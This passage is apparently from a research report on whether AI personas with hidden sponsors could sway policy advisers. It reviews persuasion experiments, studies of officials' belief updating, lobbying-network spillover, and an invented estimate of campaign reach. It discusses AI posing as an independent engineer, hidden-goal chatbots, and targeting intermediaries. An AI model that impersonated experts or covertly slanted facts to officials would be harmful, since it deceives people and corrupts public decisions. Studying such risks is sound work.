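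### Aides and friends of politicians

Counterintelligence cases come closest to the harbour story because they involve people a politician already trusts. But they are poor evidence that this kind of influence works, since most public information about them comes from accusations.

Linda Sun was an aide to two New York governors, Andrew Cuomo and Kathy Hochul, and a liaison to the Chinese community. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment covers work from about 2012 to 2023. Prosecutors accused her of secretly serving the Chinese government, including by keeping Taiwan's representatives away from the state's most senior officials, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mistrial Declared for Ex-Hochul Aide Accused of Acting for China* (2025). Newsday's *Linda Sun, ex-aide to New York governors Hochul and Cuomo* reported that prosecutors also accused her and her husband of laundering millions of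 dollars from Chinese officials and using the money to buy a $4 million house and a Ferrari. Both pleaded not guilty.

Newsday reported that the jury could not agree after five days of deliberation, and the judge declared a mistrial in December 2025. No court has therefore found that Sun acted for China. In January 2026 the judge set a retrial for 18 January 2027. Zifcak (2026), in *Ex-Hochul Aide Accused of Being Chinese Agent Can’t Pay Her Defense*, reported that the delay would give the couple time to negotiate with prosecutors or find new lawyers.

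If the accusations are true, the case is closer to bribery than to manipulation of an adviser, because Sun would have known whom she was serving and the governors would have been the ones deceived. It would also show that a trusted aide can deny a rival access to an official, whereas an invented engineer who writes letters can only add one more opinion to those the aide already hears. The effect on policy would still have been limited, since the federal government decides American policy on Taiwan, not the governor of New York.

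In January 2022, Britain's security service, MI5, warned Parliament that Christine Lee, a London solicitor, was covertly working with the United Front Work Department, a Chinese Communist Party body that cultivates influence abroad. Lee had spent years getting to know politicians and had donated hundreds of thousands of pounds, much of it to one Labour MP's office, where her son also worked. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime. She challenged the warning before a tribunal and lost in December 2024. MI5 did not publicly identify a vote or law that she had changed.

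Both cases involve years of contact in person and large sums of money, although the payments in Sun's case are only alleged. In November 2025, MI5 warned of a much cheaper method. It said Chinese intelligence officers were using the LinkedIn profiles of two recruiters to approach large numbers of people in and around Parliament, seeking information and the beginnings of longer relationships. Officers can send such messages from abroad, and AI could write more of them. But the warning was about the first approach, and MI5 did not claim that anyone contacted had influenced a policy.

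Prosecutors have also struggled to prove that an adviser passed secrets to a foreign state. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026), a jury acquitted John Rogers, a former senior adviser to the US Federal Reserve, of conspiring to steal confidential information for Chinese intelligence, but convicted him of making a false statement to investigators. The conspiracy charge concerned briefing books and notes on the Fed's discussions, not an attempt to change its decisions.

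These cases show that slow, expensive cultivation was worth attempting, or at least that security services and prosecutors believed somebody had attempted it. They don't show which of the costs AI could remove. If the donations and dinners produced most of the influence, cheaper correspondence would save a sponsor very little.

### Lawful capture compared with deception

Some people would conclude that deception is a smaller problem than open lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States grew by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In the same year, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. Companies with this much access don't need to deceive anyone with an invented engineer. They can influence which questions officials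 ask year after year, whereas a deceived aide might change one sentence in a bill. Exposure does these companies little harm, because most of what they do is already public.

This argument is persuasive about wealthy companies that officials are willing to meet. But researchers can count those companies' lobbyists and meetings only because somebody registered them. Nobody can produce a similar count for hidden sponsors, so the comparison partly reflects which kind of influence leaves records.

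The crane manufacturer, which is left out of those meetings, may have plenty of money, but it cannot buy the port operators' standing. Deception would let it borrow that standing. On Kwak's account, it would borrow the operators' identity and status, which are easier to copy, but would lack most of their personal ties.

Lawful influence can make such deception easier to hide. Where organisations don't have to disclose their funding, a front organisation that keeps its donors private looks like many honest ones.

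For most laws, open influence by established interests probably matters more than deception, because it is large, constant and well documented, though deception matters more in cases like the crane bill. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and more independent funding for research, which would help with both problems. An aide who could ask a government engineer about cranes would depend less on the port operators' lobbyist, and could also show the engineer the stranger's letter.

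## Whether AI can change a professional's mind

An AI posing as a port engineer cannot take an aide to dinner or pay for an academic's next study, so it has to rely almost entirely on what it writes. Experiments now give a good idea of how far AI can change people's minds through writing alone, but most of them tested paid participants from the general public. There is much less evidence on officials and advisers.

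### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human or AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

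The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
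| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written in their place. This practice narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

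The AI won largely by supplying more information. It sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at noticing false claims. How strongly they suspected a persuader of making things up had almost no relation to how much of the persuader's writing was wrong.

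An AI posing as a human would look odd if it answered a hard question instantly and at length. In a live chat it would have to slow down, which would leave it about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. By email it could probably keep more of its advantage, since a long memo that arrives the next morning looks normal. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it doesn't show which matters more.

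In the fourth experiment, people had a conversation about the charity Save the Children and could then give it any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21 per cent of the bonus, compared with 7 per cent for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers resurveyed people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Fading would hurt a sponsor who wants lasting support but would hardly matter in the harbour case, where the committee votes within days.

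Other work supports the main finding. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two studies in which people changed their views even though they knew they were talking to an AI. So a persona needs to pass as human mainly to get a reply, rather than to persuade. David Rand, who worked on that research, points out that getting people to engage at all is hard.

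### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to a political conversation. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and gave registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. The first kept the ordinary chatbot. The second got a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

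| | Eight weeks, hidden | One conversation, open |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The hidden campaign moved people's opinions by about a thirtieth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions vary. The estimate of 1 percentage point is also so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

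The chatbot had few chances to raise basic income and did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, although Velez and colleagues had chosen a subject connected to jobs and money and had paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered the argument. When the researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40 per cent still never encountered it.

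Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. Among people who received the argument because they were in the hidden group, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue moved no further than the others. The hidden arguments were also too brief to give readers much reason to reconsider. The passages naming basic income came to 54 words in a typical hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

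Even this mild campaign led its targets to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that argued more forcefully through its own product would probably lose more users.

### What a covert campaign has to hide

The chatbot had to hide that it was arguing for anything, so it could only mention basic income in passing. Its result is therefore weak evidence that hidden persuasion hardly works in general. The false engineer has to hide only whom he works for. He can write only about cranes and openly recommend the exemption, as a real engineer might. His letters would have more in common with the open conversation that moved people by 21 points.

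A smaller test in the same study supports this distinction. In the third week, researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to favour social media when talking to half of them. Those people's attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations compared with people who got a balanced account, and the difference was 0.10 three weeks later. The subject and questions differed from those in the main experiment, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a hidden slant seems to change attitudes to a subject much more when the conversation is about that subject.

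The 1-point result applies best to a sponsor that controls an adviser's general-purpose chatbot and uses it to promote a cause he never asks about. It applies less well when he asks about cranes and gets a slanted answer. It may also apply to the patient persona who spends a year correcting footnotes and asking for nothing, because an occasional favourable remark about the exemption would probably achieve little. The persona would eventually have to argue for the exemption, and the aide would have most reason to be suspicious then.

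Suspicion reduces persuasion but does not prevent it. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more biased than an ordinary one, but it still changed their minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some people that chatbots can follow instructions to persuade and may present facts selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut belief change by about half. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) also found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is biased. Lobbyists and aides remind themselves every day that people may be trying to persuade them with selected facts, though the aide will be less wary of someone he takes for an independent engineer.

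### Manipulation compared with ordinary argument

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative tactics make an AI more persuasive. They studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, 3,603 of whom considered a public policy. Some read one-sided arguments on cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. In half of these conversations, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, and in the others it was told not to deceive. The percentages below come from the study's counts and odds ratios for public policy.

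| What people did | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held their existing view more strongly | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave up some of their bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The model used manipulative tactics in 30 per cent of its messages when told to and in 9 per cent when not, yet the differences in results between the two versions, including in donations, could all be due to chance. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while blaming outsiders or casting doubt on other sources was associated with more. These correlations do not prove that the tactics caused the difference.

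This suggests that a campaign against advisers does not need crude pressure. Someone posing as an engineer who argues calmly from facts might be as persuasive as one who tries to frighten the aide, and would attract less notice. Staff who watch for emotional language could therefore miss the main danger, which is a misleading selection of facts from someone with a hidden interest.

A sponsor may only need to make the aide less certain. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that talking to a persuasive AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but did not increase it. Akbulut and colleagues did find that AI strengthened views, perhaps because they measured people's positions rather than their certainty. If AI produces doubt more easily than confidence, it would be more useful for delaying a bill than for getting one passed.

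Indian participants' results also differed from those of British and American participants on most measures. If the findings do not carry over reliably from one country's public to another's, they may not carry over to ministry officials either.

### Whether officials respond like everyone else

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments from 26 studies that covered both ordinary people and political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared 162 effects between the two groups. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, the groups differed significantly on only 19 effects, or about 12 per cent.

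This is weaker evidence than it seems that the AI results would hold for advisers. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that few of the experiments had affected anybody. Only 28 of the effects were significant among the public and 30 among elites. Two groups that both ignore a message will look alike, even if they would respond differently to a persuasive one. Elites differed significantly from the public in 12 of the 28 cases where the public did respond.

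Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose an argument moves the public by 10 percentage points and officials by 5. If researchers test it on 100 officials and show it to half of them, their estimate of its effect on officials will have a standard error of about 10 points. They will usually report no significant difference between officials and the public, even though the argument moved officials only half as much.

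Kertzer's work therefore gives good reason to doubt that elites are fundamentally different from other people, but it is a poor basis for predicting how far AI would move them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This modest decline is only a small clue, because the figures measure the AI's advantage over people rather than its total effect, and the better-informed participants were still members of the public.

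*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. The researchers asked each official how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, offered the findings of a real study, and then asked again. Officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the findings. On average, their estimates moved part of the way towards the study's result, and further if the study had a large sample. About a quarter of officials did not change their estimates.

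In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed people more like the harbour aide. The 162 participants at development-bank workshops included programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, whose superiors often rely on their briefings for lack of time to read research. They gave more weight to good news about a programme than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was.

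To see why the second habit matters, suppose the aide thinks replacing a crane's software costs $200,000, give or take $50,000. A new report puts it at $400,000, give or take $100,000. If the aide treats both figures as ordinary estimates with those standard errors, he should give the new report a weight of

50² ÷ (50² + 100²) = 0.2

and move to $240,000. If he ignores the report's uncertainty and treats it as equal to his own estimate, he will move to $300,000. Vivalt and Coville found a milder error than this, but it went in the same direction. A sponsor could benefit from it with a weak study that makes no false statement about its own precision.

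Expertise did not seem to remove these biases. The researchers at the workshops did not differ significantly from the officials, though the groups were small. People judged a study's precision better when they saw the number of observations than when they saw only a range. Showing the sample size may not help against fabrication, however. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials prefer large studies from places like their own, and someone inventing a study can give it any sample size and location.

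Officials in these experiments knew who had provided the research. The Brazilian mayors received it from well-known universities and the national association of municipalities, which they trusted. This fits the experiments on American legislators, in which caucus staff seemed to persuade and lobbyists did not. It is unclear whether the mayors would have believed the same findings in an email from a stranger.

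### When evidence meets a firm opinion

Politicians resist information more when they already have an opinion on the subject. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave Danish politicians evidence that sometimes contradicted their attitudes. Most of the politicians showed motivated reasoning, the tendency to fit evidence to a conclusion one already favours, and giving them more evidence made them rely more on their attitudes.

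This is a problem for AI persuasion, since AI's main advantage over people was that it could supply more information. Among members of the British public, 48 per cent of those who had opposed a position came to support it after talking to the AI. The AI made roughly 37 claims in a conversation, and a politician with a long public record on that position might treat each one as something to object to. This is a guess about how the two findings fit together, because the Danish experiment did not involve a conversational AI that could answer each objection.

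Requiring politicians to justify their judgements is a common remedy, but it may also fail. Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians who had to do this relied more on prior attitudes and less on the information in front of them. That protects them from a false expert who disagrees with them, but not from one who agrees.

The Brazilian mayors, by contrast, showed little sign of motivated reasoning, though the study could have missed a small amount. One likely reason is that few people have a political identity tied to reminder letters or preschool test scores. The harbour aide has none tied to crane software either. He will probably be hardest to persuade on the parts of the bill that divide the parties and easiest on its technical details, where a single exemption can be worth the most.

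### Beliefs about what other people think

A campaign can change an adviser's beliefs about who supports a policy without changing his own opinion of it. The large AI experiments measured participants' own opinions, but not what they thought their colleagues or constituents believed.

Congressional staff tend to assume that constituents share their own views. According to the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), the political scientist Alexander Furnas found the same tendency among government officials, lobbyists and people in the media. An adviser who likes a proposal would therefore be the least likely to question a false report that voters like it too.

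Letters from constituents are an obvious way to create such an impression. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails on current issues to some 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the AI's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since current models write far better than GPT-3. It also measured only replies, and a junior staff member can send a reply and then forget the letter.

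In June 2025 the board of the air quality agency for much of Southern California voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to move households away from gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a consultant had organised them through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy campaigns, and that when agency staff contacted some of the supposed senders, some denied having written.

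The vote was decided by a margin of two, so the comments might have mattered. But the rules also had real opponents, and nobody knows how the board would have voted without the comments. Officials are not always swayed by volume. In 2003 the American bank regulator kept to its plan despite more than 2,700 letters. Mass comments also work differently from a campaign against advisers. They imitate a crowd of strangers, whereas the chair in the harbour story relied on one haulier to tell her the mood at the docks because she knew him.

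### From belief to action at work

An aide who privately concludes that the exemption is safe helps the manufacturer only if he puts the exemption in the draft. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) examined the step from opinion to action with 14,779 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. After a conversation with an AI about a real petition, people were 13 percentage points more likely to sign it in one experiment and 20 points more likely in another.

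Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed people's opinions and how many petition signatures it got, although they could compare only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other. Supplying facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight approaches for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did.

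As in legislative subsidy theory, an AI persona might achieve most with an aide who already leans towards the exemption and only needs a reason to spend an hour on it. The sponsor would gain a drafted clause without changing anyone's opinion. However, an aide who inserts a clause may have to explain it to the chair, the port operators and the committee's lawyers, whereas signing a petition takes a minute and nobody at work will ask about it.

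The second Brazilian experiment is the best evidence that information can change official action. Hjort and colleagues invited a random selection from 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of those invited attended. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32 per cent of municipalities in the group without invitations were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality was doing so by 10 percentage points.

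This effect lasted much longer than most of the opinion change in the AI experiments, perhaps because a town that has started sending letters tends to continue. A sponsor who gets an exemption written into law has the same advantage, since the exemption remains in force even if the aide's opinion fades after the vote. But the mayors were adopting a cheap policy that served their own interests, on the advice of people they trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation from the same source, with no research behind it, might have had as large an effect. If so, most of the effect came from trust in the source, and an AI persona would first have to earn that trust or impersonate someone who already had it.

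### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have tested covert AI persuasion on working lobbyists, legislative staff or policy advisers. The AI experiments were run on members of the public, and the experiments on officials used human messengers or written research from known sources. Any estimate for the harbour aide has to combine these two kinds of evidence.

The available evidence makes it more likely than not that a well-informed AI correspondent could shift an aide's view of a technical detail he knows little about, if he reads the messages and does not doubt the sender. The evidence points to a much smaller effect on a lobbyist whose client pays him to hold a position, or on a politician with a public record on the issue. Neither judgement can be put as a percentage, because the experiments guaranteed several minutes of each participant's attention, which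 a sponsor would have to obtain from the target.

A direct test would be difficult but possible. Researchers could recruit policy staff to draft an invented bill over several weeks while corresponding with real specialists and with AI personas that have hidden sponsors. The drafts would show whether the staff had acted on the personas' claims, and interviews could establish what the staff believed and what they thought others believed.

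Such a study would need more advisers than most researchers can recruit. It would need about 800 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who adopt a clause, and more than 78,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point rise. To obtain consent, researchers would also normally have to tell staff that some correspondents might deceive them. A short warning halved the effect of AI persuasion on the public, so the study would probably underestimate the same personas' effect on an aide who had received no warning.

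## How far influence would spread, and at what scale

A claim that convinces the lobbyist or the haulier helps the manufacturer only once it reaches someone who can act on it. How much a campaign could achieve therefore depends partly on how readily a claim passes from one person to another, and on how many people a sponsor could approach before one of them complained. Researchers use the term "spillover" for a message's effect on people who never received it but know someone who did.

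### Who informs whom

Some of the best studies of who talks to whom in lobbying use data that is decades old. In *The Strength of Weak Ties in Lobbying Networks*, Carpenter, Esterling and Lazer (1998) studied health-care lobbying in Washington in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that policy information passes more through acquaintances than through close, trusted contacts. Acquaintances bring news from other circles, whereas close contacts tend to know the same things already. A lobbyist's access to officials also depended on how much access his contacts had.

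This helps a covert sponsor, because a persona can become an acquaintance by email much sooner than it can become a friend. But people usually meet their acquaintances through somebody else, and nobody in the ports business can vouch for an invented engineer. In *Friends, brokers, and transitivity* (2004), the same three researchers examined more than 40,000 pairings of lobbyists, government agencies and congressional staff, and argued that one lobbyist's decision to inform another depends heavily on the third parties they both know.

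Acquaintances may also find it harder to gain influence as an issue attracts more attention. Carpenter, Esterling and Lazer (2003), in *The Strength of Strong Ties*, simulated interest groups looking for information. When few groups needed information, groups did best by collecting acquaintances, but as demand rose they put more effort into close ties. By that logic, a stranger would find it easiest to join the conversation about crane software a year before the bill, when hardly anyone cares about the issue.

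These studies record who talked to whom, which is a long way from showing that anyone changed their mind.

### Friends who would have agreed anyway

People choose friends who resemble them, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Two legislators who dine together and vote together may have influenced each other, or they may have had similar views from the start.

Suppose half of all legislators represent districts with small ports, and 80 per cent of those legislators favour the crane exemption, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Nobody discusses it. Two legislators picked at random will agree half the time. If friends always come from the same kind of district, two friends will agree 68 per cent of the time. A researcher who compared friends with strangers would find an 18-point gap and might mistake it for influence.

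Researchers have therefore looked for cases where chance decides who sits near whom. The best is Iceland's parliament, where most members draw numbered balls from a box for their seats. Darmofal, Finocchiaro and Indridason ran more than 20,000 analyses of its votes in *Roll-call voting under random seating assignment* and found little evidence that neighbours voted alike. Lowe and Jo compared individual pairs of members in *Legislature Integration and Bipartisanship*, which makes small effects easier to detect. They found that members of different parties voted alike about 0.5 to 1 percentage points more often when the lottery put them side by side. The effect was robust only for contested bills and had disappeared by the following year.

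*Peer Effects in Legislative Voting* (Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica, 2019) found that sitting next to each other made members of the European Parliament from the same party 7 per cent less likely to vote differently. Lowe and Jo put this effect at only 0.6 percentage points, no larger than the Icelandic result, because members of the same party rarely disagree in the first place. In the European Parliament, the effect did persist after the seating changed.

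Many early members of the US House lived together in boarding houses, and housemates voted alike. *Congress and Community* covers their residences from 1801 to 1861 and shows that members tended to move in with similar colleagues, while housemates who disagreed were more likely to move apart. Accounting for this cut the estimated influence of housemates on each other's votes to half of what earlier researchers had reported.

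Seating lotteries are a hard test for influence, though, because an Icelandic member casts well over a thousand votes in a session, mostly along party lines, and the neighbour usually has nothing new to tell him. The harbour chair chose her friend and asked him a question, so his answer would probably influence her more.

### A briefing that reached the next office

Zelizer's experiments in a Southern state legislature come closer to that situation. The earlier findings concerned the legislators who received his briefings, but *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) also examines their officemates. Most members shared a suite with one or two colleagues, whom they had largely chosen themselves and who tended to be friends from the same party. Because the briefings on each bill were assigned at random, homophily, the existing similarity between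 friends, could not explain a difference between legislators whose officemates had received the research and those whose officemates had not.

The effect on officemates was about 80 per cent as large as the effect on the legislators who got the briefing. The briefings took place in weeks five to eight of a session of about fourteen weeks. They began to affect the recipients' own support around week eight or nine, but officemates did not start to follow until week ten or even twelve. Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* also reports that colleagues' cues complemented other information instead of replacing it.

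A planted claim could therefore reach nearly twice as many people without further work by the sponsor, and the second group would hear it from a friend just before the vote.

The 80 per cent figure is a rough estimate. The supplementary materials (2018) give separate results for the experiment in which both a caucus staff member and a veterans' advocate briefed legislators. After adjustment for differences between bills and legislators, the staff member's briefings raised support by 4.4 percentage points among those who received them and by 6.4 points among their officemates, with standard errors of 3.7 and 3.0. The advocate's briefings had almost no effect on the people he met (0.7 points), yet their officemates' support rose by 4.4 points. Hearing about a briefing second-hand is unlikely to work better than attending it, so these estimates probably contain a good deal of noise. They are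 consistent with a substantial spillover but are too imprecise to establish its size.

A coding error invalidated another estimate of spillover. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed an experiment in which Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave New Mexico legislators polls of their own constituents before a vote. He assumed that legislators with similar ideologies might pass the polls on to one another, and concluded that the total effect was about twice what the original study had reported. Three researchers who tried to replicate this found that the program had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology, so the analysis could not have traced who influenced whom.

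| Change in support for the bill | Original estimate (95% interval) | Corrected estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators who received a poll | −30 points (−57.5 to 0) | −25 points (−62.5 to 17.5) |
| Legislators exposed through colleagues | −22.5 points (−32.5 to −2.5) | −15 points (−32.5 to 20) |

In a correction, Coppock (2017) concludes that there is too little evidence to say that second-hand information changed anyone's vote, and that the experiment was too small to detect such an effect. The corrected estimate is still negative, so it doesn't show that spillover was absent either. The 2014 figure is mistaken, and the New Mexico experiment doesn't show how far a false claim would travel.

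### Influence over dinner

*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own article in Good Authority, gives more detail on Grose and colleagues' experiment with lobbying over dinner. A California lobbying firm randomly divided all the state's legislators into three groups. It asked one group to meet at the office and another to meet in a restaurant, and left the third alone. It made the same request for public support in both kinds of meeting. Restaurant meetings were least effective with legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's.

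The size of the effect is uncertain. Good Authority reports an increase of more than 25 percentage points, whereas Camp and colleagues cite the same experiment for an increase of 12. The smaller figure may count everyone the firm tried to invite, and the larger one only those who came. But that would mean only about half came, which fits poorly with the researchers' remark that the proportion who came was "quite high". One of the four researchers is also a partner at K Street Consulting, which could bias the findings, although random assignment gives some protection.

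Researchers sent a survey to more than 6,000 registered lobbyists in ten states. Of the 316 who replied, 90 per cent said they had lobbied legislators in at least one social setting.

The best argument for targeting intermediaries is that they can meet policymakers in person, which an AI agent cannot do. The agent only has to mislead a lobbyist in one email exchange. He will then bring the false cost figure to dinner with a policymaker, along with everything else he believes.

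### Well-connected people, and claims that need confirming

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) analyses simple models of why some people matter more than others for spreading an idea. In one, each person who adopts the idea gets a single chance to convince each of their contacts, which succeeds with a fixed probability. In another, people adopt the idea once enough of their contacts have. The problem is to choose a given number of people to start with so that the idea reaches as many others as possible.

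A computer cannot in general find the best group in a reasonable time. But both models have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. If *f*(*S*) is the number of people an idea is expected to reach from a starting group *S*, then adding a person *v* to a small group helps at least as much as adding *v* to a larger group *T* that contains it:

*f*(*S* + *v*) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* + *v*) − *f*(*T*)

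Because of this, someone who keeps adding whoever contributes most will get at least about 63 per cent of the best possible result. Diminishing returns also mean that a person with more contacts can add less reach than a person with fewer. Suppose the port operators' lobbyist talks to eight people who matter to the bill. The think-tank expert talks to six, but the lobbyist already reaches five of them. The haulier talks to only two, neither of whom knows the lobbyist. Once the lobbyist has been chosen, the haulier adds two new people and the expert adds one.

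The theory assumes knowledge of the whole map and of how persuasive each connection is, which a sponsor lacks. But in Congress, at least, expertise seems to be a fair guide to whom others follow. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change whom they follow when someone else becomes better informed. Those colleagues are presumably also the hardest to mislead about their own subject.

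For news, such as the date of a committee vote, reach matters most because people need to hear it only once. The sociologist Damon Centola argued that people adopt doubtful or burdensome ideas only after several of their contacts have done so, a pattern he called complex contagion. Such ideas therefore spread best in tight clusters, where people's friends know each other and each person hears the idea repeatedly. In an online experiment he published in 2010, 54 per cent of people in clustered networks signed up for a health forum, compared with 38 per cent in networks with random links.

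The claim that "the exemption is safe" is closer to this kind of idea than to news. Suppose four people advise the chair, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of repeating the claim to her. She has a 34 per cent chance of hearing it at least once but only a 5 per cent chance of hearing it at least twice. If the campaign works harder on those four and triples each one's chance to 30 per cent, her chance of hearing it at least once rises to 76 per cent, and her chance of hearing it at least twice rises almost sevenfold, to 35 per cent. If the chair needs to hear it twice, the sponsor should concentrate on her immediate circle, and the expert whose contacts overlap with the lobbyist's becomes more useful than the haulier.

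Later work suggests that this advantage is rarer than Centola's results imply. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) weighs reinforcement, which clusters provide, against reach, which random links provide. Clustered networks did at least 5 per cent better only when reinforcement at least doubled the basic chance of adoption, and most studies of real behaviour find weaker reinforcement than that. This result concerns how many people in a whole network adopt something, which matters much less to a sponsor who needs a particular chair to believe a particular claim.

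### An invented estimate

Nobody has measured how these steps combine in a covert campaign, so every number in the following estimate is invented. Suppose a sponsor uses AI to approach 500 intermediaries. Of these, 20 per cent engage, which gives 100 correspondents. The campaign persuades 10 per cent of them, or ten people. Three of the ten pass the view on to a decision-maker, and each of the three has a 5 per cent chance of changing a decision. The expected result is

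500 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.15 decisions.

If all 500 people act independently, about 86 in 100 such campaigns would change nothing.

Doubling any one of the rates doubles the answer, but some of the guesses could be further off than others. The table changes one rate at a time, over a range that the evidence doesn't rule out, and keeps the others fixed.

| Step | Starting guess | Range | Decisions changed |
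|---|---|---|---|
| Engages | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Is persuaded | 10% | 2% to 40% | 0.03 to 0.60 |
| Passes the view on | 30% | 10% to 80% | 0.05 to 0.40 |
| Changes a decision | 5% | 0.05% to 20% | 0.0015 to 0.60 |

The last step is the most uncertain, with a range that covers a factor of 400. The low end is Kang's estimate of how much all lobbying together changed an energy policy's chance of becoming law, which is probably too low for a sentence in an early draft. The high end assumes someone like the harbour aide, who pastes in what he receives. Most of the experiments have measured the persuasion rate, whose range covers a factor of 20. A sponsor would need 40,000 campaigns to change one decision if every rate were at its lowest, while one campaign would change 16 decisions if every rate were at its highest. That range is too wide to show how dangerous these campaigns are,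 but it suggests that researchers would learn more from following advice into drafts than from another test of whether chatbots persuade.

The calculation also stops after one retelling. If each person who hears the claim convinces an average of 0.3 others, who then do the same, the total grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. At Zelizer's 0.8, it would grow fivefold if the chain never ended, but the officemates he studied had only one or two colleagues in the suite, so the chain would quickly run out of people.

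An average doesn't show how influence is distributed, which is more important. A 5 per cent average chance of changing a decision could mean that every intermediary has a 5 per cent chance, or that one in ten has a 50 per cent chance and the others have none. In the second case, a sponsor who managed to approach 50 of the influential intermediaries would change 0.15 decisions on average, the same as one who approached 500 intermediaries at random.

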